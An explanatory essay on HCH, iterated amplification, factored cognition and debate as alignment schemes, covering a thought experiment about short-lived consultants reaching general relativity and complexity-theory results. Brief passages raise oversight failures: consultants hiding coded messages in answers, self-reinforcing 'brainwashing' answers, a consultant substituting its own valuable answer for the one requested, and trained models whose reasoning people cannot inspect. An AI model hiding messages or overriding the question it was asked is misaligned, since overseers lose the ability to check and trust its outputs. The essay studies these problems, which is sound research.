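# How far question-answering trees of short-lived human consultants can carry intellectual progress

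## The schemes and the claim made for them

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined procedure for answering questions. A person gets a question and a limited time to think, and may pass parts of the question to exact copies of themselves. Each copy gets the same limited time and may consult further copies. The people in the resulting tree are called consultants. Each consultant sees only the question they receive and the answers to any questions they send on, and drops out after replying. A consultant's lifetime is the time they have to think, which ranges from a few minutes to a day in most discussions.

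The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers needed a standard for work that no single person can do or judge, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. If a big enough tree of ordinary people could do such work, its answers could serve as that standard. Researchers disagree about whether a tree could do the work. An expert's knowledge usually takes years of study and a science takes generations to develop, but nobody in the tree lives long enough to study a subject.

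### How HCH works

The definition comes from Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a short post that first appeared in January 2016. In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he could consult the machine. When Hugh asks a question, he gets the answer a copy of himself would give, and that copy could consult another copy, who could consult another, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best way so far to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems.

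Mathematics gives the clearest case. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, imagined Hugh facing a conjecture that he cannot prove. Hugh sees that he could prove it from three smaller results, lemmas A, B and C, so he asks the machine about each. The copy who receives A is stuck too, but sees that A would follow from three still smaller lemmas. The copy who receives the first of those sees how to prove it and writes out the proof. The copy working on A gets back a proof, a disproof or a "could not tell" for each of the three, and either writes up a conclusion about A or asks another question. Nobody below the top needs to know what the conjecture was. The arrangement is wasteful because consultants in different branches may prove the same useful lemma thousands of times without hearing of one another.

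The definition looks circular, and Richard Kennaway, another commenter, asked where the recursion stops. It never stops if, for example, Hugh forwards every question unchanged, because every copy then does the same and nobody does any work. Even forwarding a question once gains nothing, because the copy who receives it has the same knowledge and time as Hugh. Hugh can end the recursion by following a rule, which every copy then follows too: answer the question if you can, and otherwise ask only about things smaller than it. Kennaway added that the rule works only if "smaller" refers to an ordering in which no chain of ever smaller questions runs on for ever. Every branch then reaches a question that somebody can answer alone. For problems that seem to loop, where A depends on B and B on A, Vaniver suggested that consultants pass down a record of the questions above them and be free to report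 that they got nowhere.

Christiano agreed with a commenter called cousin_it that, without such a rule, more than one set of answers can also satisfy the definition, and some of them are bad. cousin_it's example was an answer that brainwashes its reader into giving the same answer, which makes it consistent with itself. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the non-profit research group Ought, describes a blunter way to guarantee that the process ends. Each question has a budget of further calls, and a consultant who asks a sub-question must give it a share of what remains.

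Kennaway also objected that even if the machine runs faster than Hugh, it only delivers the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, sooner. This is partly right, because one Hugh with unlimited time could work through all the lemmas himself. But he would learn as he went, and by the thousandth lemma he would be a better mathematician than when he started. The tree replaces him with thousands of Hughs who each start without that experience. The main dispute is whether this loses anything that matters.

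In a later comment on the post, Rafael Harth writes HCH as a family of schemes, HCH(h, t), where h is the human and t is the lifetime. Time stops for a consultant who is waiting for an answer, so delegating uses up none of t. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates the scale with a person who has 15 minutes and a computer. They could look things up and do calculations, but could not learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. Now they can pass up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers seem to come at once. If each copy has 100 assistants, and each of those has 100 more, the tree holds 1,010,101 people and about 250,000 hours of thought, or some 126 working years at 2,000 hours a year. One more level brings the total above 12,000 working years. Such a tree has plenty of labour, but nobody in it has spent more than 15 minutes on the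 problem.

### Weak and strong HCH

Under the 2016 definition, now called weak HCH, a consultant sends a question, gets one answer, and can never go back to the copy who gave it. Ought's taxonomy uses the question "What is 351 × 5,019?" A consultant might ask one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 50 × 5,019, then add the last 5,019 without help: 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669. Neither copy knows that its answer is part of a larger calculation. If one of the figures looks wrong, the consultant cannot ask the copy who gave it how they worked it out, and can only ask a new copy a new question.

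Strong HCH, which Christiano set out in a later post, lifts that restriction. Consultants can carry on a conversation with the same copy, and they can pass pointers, which are short references to a large object or to another consultant. Pointers matter because a short-lived consultant cannot read much. As Ought noted, a tree that must write everything out in its messages fails even at sorting a million items, because nobody could give the first person the whole list. With a pointer, a consultant can read a small part of the list or pass it on without reading it.

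Suppose a consultant has a pointer to a long novel and wants to know why the hero crashed the car. The consultant sends the pointer and the question to a copy, who answers that the hero crashed because of a letter. The consultant asks the same copy which letter, then gives a colleague working on the novel's ending a pointer to that copy. In weak HCH, the novel would not fit into the question, the follow-up would go to a new copy that hadn't seen the first question, and the first copy would no longer exist for the colleague to consult.

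Real people do not quite fit this picture, because nobody can save a person's state of mind and resume it later. Ought instead saved the workspace, the written record of questions, notes and answers. A different worker picks up the record and replies to the follow-up as well as the record allows. In a practical version of strong HCH, then, only the writing persists, and anything the first worker understood but did not write down is lost.

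The hope for strong HCH still rests on that shared writing. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, puts accumulated knowledge in a memory that all the consultants share, and compares the consultants to ants that keep a colony running. Its author admitted being unsure how the details would work. In theory, weak and strong HCH differ a good deal. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* claims that training towards weak HCH can reach the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and that training towards strong HCH can reach every problem that an algorithm can decide.

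### Iterated amplification

Nobody can hire a million copies of one person, so *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train an AI model towards the tree's answers without building the tree. Its example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A model could learn to copy people's snap judgements of the designs, but those may be poor. It could instead learn from how transit systems turn out, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive.

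Iterated amplification instead trains a model in a loop. A person, H, takes a question, puts a series of sub-questions to a model, X, and composes an answer from the replies. Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes this team of one person and several copies of the model. Training then adjusts X to give the team's answer in one step. H then works with the improved X, and the loop repeats. To save H's time, a second model learns to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how H would combine the replies, and it replaces H on most of the training questions.

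At the start X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone. X learns to copy the easy answers that H can give unaided. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, and X learns those answers in turn. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree that X imitates. If every person asked two sub-questions and imitation were perfect, a hundred rounds would yield a model that answers like a tree of about 10³⁰ people, although no round used more than one person and a few calls to the model.

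HCH is an ideal, and Christiano's original post distinguished it from versions that somebody could build. For a prediction algorithm P, he defined HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Such a system cannot be more capable than P, and Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable. He guessed that a version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a human rates highly, would probably match the underlying algorithm in capability, and that a version built on prediction alone probably would not. A trained model can therefore fail either by imitating the tree badly or by accurately imitating a tree that is wrong.

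Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than a single copy. They argued that this assumption is modest because the collaboration need not be efficient. If ten agents together do only 10 per cent better than one, X still has something to learn from. For the transit designs, one copy of X might compare usefulness, another cost, and others might look for risks. Cost splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption, and an estimate of construction costs can begin from comparable projects. H stays in charge because combining the pieces requires value judgements, such as which risks a city should accept.

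The assumption is plausible for a first step, and probably for a tenth. But it is only that X can improve from its current level, and it must hold again at every level. If the replies to sub-questions stop helping at some point, X stops improving there, however many rounds follow. The paper's experiments used toy problems and a fixed program in place of H, so they could not show where that point lies for people.

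### Why lifetimes are short

The definition of HCH does not require short lifetimes. If t were ten years, many doubts about the tree's powers would fade, since each consultant could complete a degree before replying. Training is what limits t, because a model that imitates human thinking needs a great many samples of it, and short samples take little labour to produce. A thousand people working full time can produce a million ten-minute samples in about a month. A ten-year sample takes ten years no matter how many people are hired, and a million of them would require ten million years of labour. There is also a minimum for t, since a consultant needs enough time to read the question and do some thinking.

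The long sample is also hard to record. Ought wanted to turn thinking into data for machine learning, and the only concrete method it knew was to capture the explicit actions that people take in narrow contexts. Someone who ponders a problem for a decade leaves behind a conclusion and some notes, but much of the thinking is never written down. If a person instead sees one page, has 15 minutes and types a sub-question, nearly all the thinking that matters is recorded.

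Small steps were also meant to let people check the work. A later tutorial by Ought, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts systems that learn only from final results with systems in which people supervise the individual reasoning steps. If every step is small enough to read, a person can approve or reject each one, and there is no long-lived mind that could form an unwelcome plan unseen.

This hope is shakier than the argument from cheap data. A short lifetime does not by itself stop anyone from hiding a coded message in an answer. Ought also worried that a tree could go wrong even when no consultant appears to make a mistake, because nobody sees the whole tree. Iterated amplification also discards the tree once X has learned from it. Christiano and colleagues expected the trained model to find its own way to the answers, and counted this as an advantage because splitting a problem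 into independent pieces is often much less efficient than thinking about it as a whole. But people cannot inspect the model's own steps the way they can inspect the steps that produced the training answers.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Factored cognition is the practice of doing a thinking task in small pieces, each of which somebody can solve without knowing the whole. The factored cognition hypothesis is a claim about how far the practice reaches. Informally, it holds that people can perform any task by breaking it into smaller and smaller subtasks until a human can do the smallest ones. Applied to HCH it becomes more exact: for every question, HCH returns the correct answer. With the two settings written out, it reads:

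*There is a human h and a short lifetime t such that, for every question Q, HCH(h, t) answers Q correctly.*

The lifetime t comes before the question Q in the claim, so the same t has to serve for every question. If t could grow with the difficulty of Q, the claim would be nearly empty, because one could always give the first consultant as long as the question needs. Taken literally, "every question" is too strong, because no amount of thinking can supply evidence that the tree does not have. The version worth arguing over is limited to questions that an able person could answer after years of study, or a scientific community after generations, from evidence that the tree can also consult. Ought did not assert even that much; it set out to learn which tasks, "if any", would stay out of reach.

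For HCH to work, a good way to split each question must exist, and the consultants must also find it in the time they have, without knowing the answer in advance. Debate, a related scheme in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges one small disputed step, leaves less of this search to the human.

*Epistemology of HCH* distinguishes several things people may mean when they ask what HCH can do, including its power, its competitiveness with other ways of building AI, and its alignment with the human inside it. Hugh's conjecture shows how the scheme could have one of these without another. The tree cannot reach the answer if the proof needs an idea that no consultant ever has, and more copies of the same person may not help. If the consultants instead find the proof by dividing up every possible string of symbols and checking them all, the tree does reach the answer,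 but only with more computation than anyone could supply, unless a trained model happens to learn a shortcut.

An answer may also come back promptly but be hard to trust. One consultant may have passed a false lemma up the tree. Another may have good motives for not answering the question. *Epistemology of HCH* discusses Joe Collman's argument that someone who cares about the world, given the chance to send a very valuable message, might send a cure for a cancer instead of the dull fact requested. Whether the tree can be trusted is a large subject of its own, and it bears on intellectual progress mainly where errors spread from one answer to the next.

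What HCH can solve is harder to separate from how large a tree it needs. A defender can often maintain that HCH could solve a problem by adding consultants, even enough for a brute search. A critic can often reply that no training method would approximate a tree of that size, and both claims can be true of the same tree.

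## Could thinkers who live one day get from no calculus to general relativity?

In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it imagined an HCH tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can ask ten questions of the next level down, and asked what the hardest problem such a tree could solve would be. Christiano replied that it depends on the human, but he thought the answer was roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if consultants can use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

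Leibniz first published calculus, the mathematics of rates of change, in 1684. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, dates from 1915. cousin_it objected that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe the typical days of people at different levels of the tree. Nobody replied in the thread, so the reasoning behind the estimate doesn't appear there.

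The estimate is also ambiguous about whether the consultants have modern textbooks. If they do, they only need to find the right pages and apply them. The estimate is relevant to intellectual progress only if the consultants know algebra and geometry, but no calculus, and must work out general relativity for themselves from a record of observations.

### Three million years, one day at a time

The tree has enough labour. Counting the top consultant as the first level, it holds 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 people. At a day each, they do about 3 million years of thinking. By comparison, if 10,000 people (a generous guess) had worked on mathematics and physics throughout the years from 1684 to 1915, they would have put in about 2.3 million years.

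However, nine-tenths of that labour comes from consultants on the last level, who each have a day and nobody to ask. The 11,111 people on the top five levels decide what everyone else works on, and they have only 30 years of thinking time between them. Each question from the top consultant gets 304,000 years of thinking, while a question from the sixth level gets three years and one from the ninth gets a day.

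The work can also be long and serial. If every consultant sends all ten questions at once, the longest chain of dependent thought is ten days, one for each level. If every consultant instead asks one question at a time, with the clock stopped while they wait for the answer, later questions can build on earlier answers, and the chain can run through the whole tree and last 3 million years. Ought describes a simpler arrangement with the same effect, a line of workers who each receive the problem, the previous worker's draft and the number of turns left. The line can continue for as long as each worker has time to read the notes and add to them.

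That last condition is demanding, because someone who asks ten questions one after another over an eight-hour day has 48 minutes each time to read the last answer, decide what it means and write the next question. Work done in the third million years can build on work from the first, but only through what people can read and write in 48 minutes.

### A possible tree

Suppose Hugh is at the top of the tree again. He is good at algebra and school geometry but has never encountered calculus. He receives a pointer to an archive of measurements taken up to 1900, and must say what laws govern falling bodies, planets and light.

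A sensible first question is how to use the other nine questions. The copy who gets it might return a one-page plan: find the rules of motion, then those of light and electricity, list what these rules fail to explain, and look for conflicts between them. There is a separate dispute about whether copies can find a good plan by dividing up the search.

Hugh's second question asks for the rules of motion. Several levels down, a copy gets a table of how far a ball has fallen at each moment and must say how fast the ball was moving after exactly one second. The distances fit 5t² metres. Between 1 second and 1 + h seconds, the average speed is (5(1 + h)² − 5)/h, which simplifies to 10 + 5h. That is 10.5 metres per second over a tenth of a second and 10.05 over a hundredth. The copy sees that the average approaches 10 as the interval shrinks, and so invents the derivative in an afternoon at most.

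The invention may be lost immediately. The question was how fast the ball was moving, so the copy would naturally answer "10 metres per second" and then be gone. The method survives only if the copy thinks to mention it, or if the person above asked for a method that works on any curve. A Hugh who had trained for life in the tree might make a habit of reporting anything reusable. His answer would then be half a page with a name for the operation, a recipe, a few rules (the rate of change of t² is 2t, that of t³ is 3t²) and pointers to the proofs. The consultant above could turn 5t² into 10t without having seen why it works, and could pass the pointers to everyone below.

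Planets are harder. The Sun's pull on a planet changes as the planet moves, and the movement depends on the pull. A physicist would write this down as an equation about rates of change and recognise its solution. Someone who met the derivative this morning would not, and here cousin_it's objection applies in full. But the consultants have a way round it. They can move the planet along in tiny steps by plain arithmetic and compare the result with the archive. This is very slow, but the tree has plenty of people for it. The comparison would leave a small misfit in the orbit of Mercury, which turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law of gravity can explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

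The branch on light and electricity also needs ideas that take more than a day to learn, since the laws of electricity describe fields that vary through space and time. If the branch succeeds, it returns special relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light. This conflicts with Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance. Anyone who reads a summary of both theories can spot the conflict in minutes.

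Somebody must then connect gravity to geometry. A one-day thinker could reach the first half of this idea, which is that a person in free fall feels no gravity, because all bodies fall alike whatever they are made of. Einstein had this thought in 1907. The other half is the geometry of curved spaces, which mathematicians had developed in the nineteenth century. Einstein did not know it well, so in 1912 he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. Hugh's tree may contain nobody who knows this geometry, because nobody in it studies curved spaces unless someone higher in the tree has a reason to ask about them.

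If consultants have looked into both curved geometry and gravity, someone still has to read about both to see the link. Two people who walk due north from different points on the equator start out parallel and meet at the pole. Two balls dropped side by side also start out parallel, and drift together as they fall towards the centre of the Earth. A reader who has both facts needs only a moment to connect them. But by the time the summaries reach one reader, several people have shortened each of them without knowing which details would matter, and either fact may be missing.

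The consultants could also look for the link by brute force. Suppose they list 1,000 puzzling physical facts and 1,000 mathematical structures, and give each of the million pairs to a copy who has a day to judge whether they fit. That takes about 2,700 years of thought, less than 1 per cent of what one of Hugh's ten questions provides. If the copies call one pair in a hundred promising, another of his questions can provide 30 years of work on each of those 10,000 pairs. The search is feasible as long as curved geometry is on the list and a copy can learn enough about it in a day to see that it fits.

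The next step, finding an equation for how matter curves space and time, looks hardest for one-day thinkers. Describing the curvature at a single point in four dimensions takes twenty numbers, and students usually reach this material after years of mathematics. Still, consultants can write down each of the equation's requirements separately. It has to hold in any system of coordinates, agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak, and be consistent with the conservation of energy and momentum. One copy can test a candidate equation against Newton's law while another tests it for conservation.

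Christiano wrote in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that consultants would need to pass around ideas such as the theory that reality is the one thing satisfying both constraint A and constraint B. One person would be responsible for representing A and another for B.

In 1912 and 1913, Einstein considered equations close to the right ones but dropped them, partly because he wrongly believed they disagreed with Newton's law. He came back to them in 1915, after two years of trouble with the alternative. A copy of Hugh who makes the same mistake sends a "no" up the tree and disappears. To correct the mistake, someone must suspect that particular answer among the many thousands the tree has produced.

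### What the estimate takes for granted

The estimate assumes that people can divide a field into lessons of a day or less. Calculus courses are already taught in hour-long lessons, but students need to remember the first thirty-nine to follow the fortieth. A consultant needs a lesson that can be understood on its own, and this is easier to write for some ideas than for others. The rules for derivatives fit on a page, but curvature in four dimensions builds on several layers of earlier ideas, and a lesson that explains all of them takes more than a day.

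A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised the same worry about scientists who live for a week. On the most interesting problems, a scientist might spend the whole week learning what others had done and vanish before adding anything, as would each successor. Christiano answered that nobody has to learn all of it, because the consultants can divide the knowledge among many people. He called it an open question whether that works, and asked for an example of scientific understanding that short-lived people could not divide this way.

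One candidate comes from Yudkowsky's post, which imagines copies of someone who starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it. Yudkowsky could not see how they would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on rates of change of rates of change, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a program that did the thinking for them. Christiano saw a good chance that people could learn to break up such a task without blindly following a program, and in 2018 he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later he wrote that they had not arrived and that progress had been much slower than he had hoped.

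The estimate also assumes that consultants can use a result without understanding it, as people often do when they use a table of integrals. Christiano went further and claimed that anything people can formalise, including calculus, is easy to distribute. In his view, intuition only helps someone quickly reach conclusions that they could also reach by following the formal rules, given far more time. This is the best available answer to cousin_it, because nobody in the tree has to be fluent in calculus if a large group can slowly do what a fluent person does at a glance.

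But "far more time" can exceed even 3 million years. Suppose that each step of a derivation offers ten things to try, and a fluent person sees which one is right. People without that skill have to try them all. A derivation of five steps has 100,000 possible routes, which take 274 years at a day each. A derivation of ten steps has ten billion, nine times the number of consultants in the tree. Novices can avoid this search only if they can tell along the way which attempts are going well, and that ability is a large part of fluency. So cousin_it's objection leaves open whether the tree can succeed, but it identifies the lack of fluency as a source of extra work, and Christiano's short reply doesn't estimate how much.

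People who use results they don't understand are also bad at noticing wrong ones. Ought points out that one consultant's wrong answer can spoil the final answer if the people who rely on it are careless. Asking again doesn't help in HCH, because an exact copy given the same question in the same words gives the same answer. A consultant has to get the result another way or have someone look for the mistake. Ought also considers keeping every workspace open after it produces an answer. A later worker could then correct the answer, and the system would mark everything that depended on it for review. In Hugh's tree, this would let someone reconsider the rejected equation.

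The last assumption is that somebody supplies the observations, which thinking cannot replace. Christiano intended amplification only to find good ways of handling data as they come in. An archive from 1684 would contain no experiments on electromagnetism and no sign of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

The choice of data can also give away much of the answer. If the archive contains fifty well-chosen measurements, whoever chose them has already done part of the physics. Even the figure of 43 arcseconds came from decades of work by astronomers who knew calculus, so giving it to people with "no calculus" gives them some of the benefit of calculus. The fairest test would supply raw records of everything measured by 1900 and let the consultants work out what matters.

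### Ten minutes, a day or a year

Changing the lifetime changes both the total amount of thought and what one head can hold.

| Lifetime | Thought in a ten-level tree | What one consultant can take in |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 21,000 years | A page of notes and one narrow question |
| A day | 3 million years | The idea of a derivative and some rules for using it |
| A year | 1.1 billion years | Courses in calculus and mechanics, and a start on curved spaces |

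Total thinking time matters less than the time each consultant has, because adding more people can make up a shortfall in the total. Two extra levels bring the ten-minute tree back to about 2 million years of thinking, but they don't help a consultant who needs an hour to understand the question.

If consultants live for ten minutes, even the easy steps in Hugh's tree become doubtful. The copy with the falling ball could work out one average speed, but probably wouldn't ask what happens when the interval shrinks. With a day, that step and the thought about falling bodies are easy, but orbits, fields and curvature remain out of reach for any one person. With a year, cousin_it's objection about calculus no longer applies, since a first university course takes a few months. Learning curved geometry would be a stretch and would leave a consultant little time for research. However long consultants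 live, they still need observations, and there is no guarantee that any of them will ask about curved spaces.

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each could really fail to match one scientist working for a year. The sceptic conceded the point, and even thought it plausible that large teams of one-week scientists could safely reproduce any human intellectual progress. But the sceptic thought ten million scientists with ten minutes each would not match one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors" who carry out steps that mean nothing to them. Those ten million would have about 190 years of thinking time in total, roughly 10,000 times as much as the scientist with a week.

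The sceptic's reason was the time it takes to catch up. If a newcomer needs a day or two to absorb what others have found, someone with a week can spend most of it on new work, while someone with half an hour can't start. By that estimate a day is just too short, so cousin_it's tree would narrowly fail. But the estimate was a guess, and it assumed people with a scientist's training, so Hugh would need longer.

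### One person thinking for a very long time

People often explain HCH as a stand-in for one person with far more time. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes introduced it as a model of what a human would answer if they could think more and had more resources. This comparison makes the estimate sound modest, since a clever person with 3 million years and a good archive would very likely reach general relativity.

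Describing the tree as one person who thinks for centuries is misleading, because that person would keep what they learned. They would remember the equations they had rejected, and might connect a fact about falling bodies with something they had read about curved surfaces a century before. In the tree, such a connection can happen only if someone's question or answer brings both facts to the same reader on the same day.

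A person who thinks for a long time is better treated as an upper limit on what the tree can do, since that person could play every consultant in turn. Christiano agreed in his replies to Yudkowsky that amplification does no better than letting the human think for as long as they like, but he believed that people with only a short time each would still converge on good enough answers.

A closer comparison is a person who forgets each day overnight and wakes up knowing only what they knew the morning before. In weak HCH, this person gets a single question each morning. With pointers, they also get access to an enormous library of their own notes, and have one day to decide what to read. One advantage over a long life is that Hugh starts every day of the tree as the same person, whereas nobody knows what 3 million years of thinking would do to someone's sanity or values.

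## What short-lived consultants can compute in principle

Christiano's estimate about general relativity depends on guesses about what people can do in a day. Researchers can instead prove results about the tree by replacing the person with a simple mathematical model and using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take.

### A consultant as a polynomial-time procedure

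*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) lets the stand-in for the human be any procedure that runs in polynomial time. On a question of length n, the number of steps such a procedure takes never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For a question 50 symbols long, a procedure that takes n³ steps needs 125,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a quadrillion. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough test of what is practical, and adding, sorting and checking a formal proof line by line all meet it.

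Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, used the same stand-in to compare several training schemes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumed that training succeeds perfectly and asked which yes-or-no problems the resulting model would always get right if the human followed a suitable strategy. The table shows his results with a correction he published soon afterwards. Each class includes the ones above it, and a scheme might also solve problems outside the class listed for it.

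| Class | Problems in it | Scheme that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those that take polynomial time | A model that imitates one person |
| PSPACE | Those that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take | Debate |
| EXP | Those that take at most exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps | Weak HCH |
| R | Those that some program always settles eventually | Strong HCH |

A polynomial-time machine is a poor stand-in for a real person. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that nobody can multiply a trillion numbers together, although that takes only polynomial time, and that people can solve small cases of problems thought to lie outside P. The machine also gets more time for longer questions, whereas each consultant in HCH has a lifetime t that is fixed in advance.

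Some later work on debate treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions, without describing the person. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) take this approach and try to solve many kinds of problem while asking the black box few questions. An algorithm, which corresponds to a plan in ordinary language, determines what to ask. This is closer to how people work, but somebody still has to come up with the plan.

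### Trying every case

The simplest way to see what a tree can do is to give it a logical formula in which each variable is either 0 (false) or 1 (true):

*There exists an x such that, for all y, there exists a z such that (x or y) is true and y differs from z.*

The formula describes a game. Alice picks x, Bob picks y, Alice picks z, and Alice wins if both conditions hold. The formula is true if Alice can win whatever Bob does.

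A consultant who gets such a formula asks two smaller questions, one for each value of the first variable. The top consultant asks one copy whether Alice can win with x = 0 and another whether she can win with x = 1. Those two do the same with y, and the four below them with z. The eight consultants at the bottom have no variables left and only check whether the two conditions hold.

| x and y | Alice wins with z = 0 | Alice wins with z = 1 | Does a winning z exist? |
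|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | No | No | No |
| 0 and 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 and 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

The consultants who set y need a "yes" for both values, because Bob chooses y. The one with x = 0 gets a "no" for y = 0, and the one with x = 1 gets two yeses. The top consultant needs only one "yes", so the formula is true. This took 15 consultants, and none of them had to do more than combine two short answers.

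With 40 variables, the lowest level alone needs 2⁴⁰ consultants, or about 1.1 trillion. If each works for ten minutes, they would spend 21 million years in total. But the tree is only 41 levels deep, and every question is short.

One patient person could do the same job on a single sheet of paper by working through the settings in order, keeping a provisional answer for each variable and erasing finished work. PSPACE is the class of problems that someone could solve with a modest amount of paper and unlimited time, and computer scientists have proved that each of them can be rewritten as a formula of this kind without becoming much longer. A consultant who knows only how to split formulas can therefore handle the whole class. These problems include deciding whether the first player can force a win at Go with a limit on the number of turns, and predicting how a physical process will look after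 exponentially many steps, provided that a description of its state stays short.

Ought gives each sub-question a maximum budget, and any unused part goes back to the consultant who asked. The three-variable formula needs at most 14 calls below the top. A formula with 18 variables needs up to 524,286, and one with 19 needs up to just over a million. If the top consultant asks about x = 1 first and hears "yes", there is no need to ask about x = 0, and half the budget is left. Even with returned budget, each extra variable can double the number of calls.

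### Following a machine step by step

Hubinger's proofs use a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape according to a short list of rules. Any program can run on one, so consultants who can carry out a Turing machine's steps can run any program.

In his first proof for weak HCH, each question contains the machine's current state and everything on its tape. The consultant carries out one step and asks a copy what the machine will output from there. The last consultant sees the machine halt, and the consultants pass its output back up the line. The method works only if the whole tape fits into a question, which limits it to PSPACE.

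*Weak HCH accesses EXP* gets further by never sending the tape. A consultant might be asked for the machine's state after step 500 and the symbol it is then reading. The consultant asks for the state and symbol after step 499, along with the symbols immediately to the left and right, and applies the machine's rules once to get the answer. Other consultants look up symbols further along the tape in the same way. The questions stay short because even a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

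Following a machine through 100 steps this way takes more than 10³⁰ consultants, because consultants in different branches keep asking the same questions. Only about 10,000 of the questions are distinct, so a system that saved and reused every answer would need about 10,000 consultants. Ought considered this technique, called caching, but set it aside because it affects efficiency, not what a tree can do in theory.

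With pointers, the consultants can go back to the simpler method. Each one receives the machine's state, the symbol it is reading, a pointer to the tape on the left and another to the tape on the right. Each pointer leads to one symbol and a pointer to the rest of the tape on that side. To move the machine one place to the right, the consultant attaches the newly written symbol to the left-hand part and opens the right-hand pointer to find the next symbol. Later steps take no more effort than earlier ones, however long the tape has become.

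The proof that the answer is correct works backwards from the machine's last step. The consultant who sees the machine about to stop gives the correct answer. Each earlier consultant passes that answer on, so the consultant at the top also answers correctly. Strong HCH can therefore solve any problem that some program can settle in every case. This leaves out only undecidable problems, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

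The pointers have to be tamper-proof. If one consultant could change what lies behind a pointer, another would read a tape that the machine never wrote. Under Ought's rules, a consultant makes a pointer by putting square brackets around part of a message. The recipient can't change what is behind it and has to make a new pointer for a new version. This also keeps each consultant's job of helping the person who asked clear. If consultants could edit shared data, they would also have to think about effects on people they know nothing about.

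Pointers to people are more difficult because, as Ought put it, "Humans are not functional data structures", so it gave follow-up questions to new workers. The same problem arises even when a consultant only waits for a reply. Ought considered stopping the clock during the wait, but a real person would keep thinking. It also considered having the consultant write a simple program in advance to combine the replies, but then the consultant couldn't react to them. It preferred to bring in a new worker here too. This loses nothing when consultants are following a Turing machine, since the question already contains everything the next worker needs, but a scientist with a half-formed idea may lose most of it.

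### Answers that depend only on each other

The proof also shows what goes wrong when the machine never stops. Suppose it alternates forever between two situations, A and B. The consultant who gets A asks what happens from B, and the consultant who gets B asks what happens from A. If everyone answers "yes", or everyone answers "no", then every consultant has correctly passed on the reply they received. Each of these is a fixed point, a set of answers that the procedure leaves unchanged, and the definition of HCH does not determine which one results.

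Training has the same weakness, because a model gets a perfect score once its answers match those of a human who consults it. Besides the brainwashing answer, cousin_it imagined a tree convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof, and wondered whether training would find the right fixed point when there are several. Christiano replied that if there is a bad solution, "you need to do work to rule it out", and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the good one by itself.

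Budgets make the chain of questions end, because a consultant whose budget has run out must answer alone or admit they can't. Every answer can then be traced to somebody's own judgement, and there is only one possible set of answers for a given human. But budgets also limit the tree's reach, since any given budget leaves some decidable problems too big for it to solve.

### How debate spares the human

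PSPACE is standardly described using either games of polynomial length or repeated splitting to a polynomial depth. Irving and colleagues noted that debate matches the game description and amplification matches the splitting one, so they expected the two methods to have similar powers in theory. The methods leave very different amounts of work to people.

Suppose the question is how many primes are below 2⁴⁰. A tree can halve the range repeatedly until about a trillion consultants each test one number, while those above them add up the results. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half. If she is lying about the total, she must also be lying about at least one of the halves, and Bob picks out one that is wrong. They then split that half in the same way. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check some additions and test that number.

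*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit with about a million gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one he thinks is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify the gate, then its output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

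This saves human time, but Alice still has to know how many primes there are. The theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that a winning strategy may exist even if no model can find or learn it. They doubt that any physical machine will solve the worst cases even of NP-hard problems, which are thought to be easier than the hardest problems in PSPACE. They think AI systems are more likely to outdo people by learning facts about the world that people haven't learned than by raw computation. If so, complexity classes measure the wrong advantage, and the objection applies to amplification as much as to debate.

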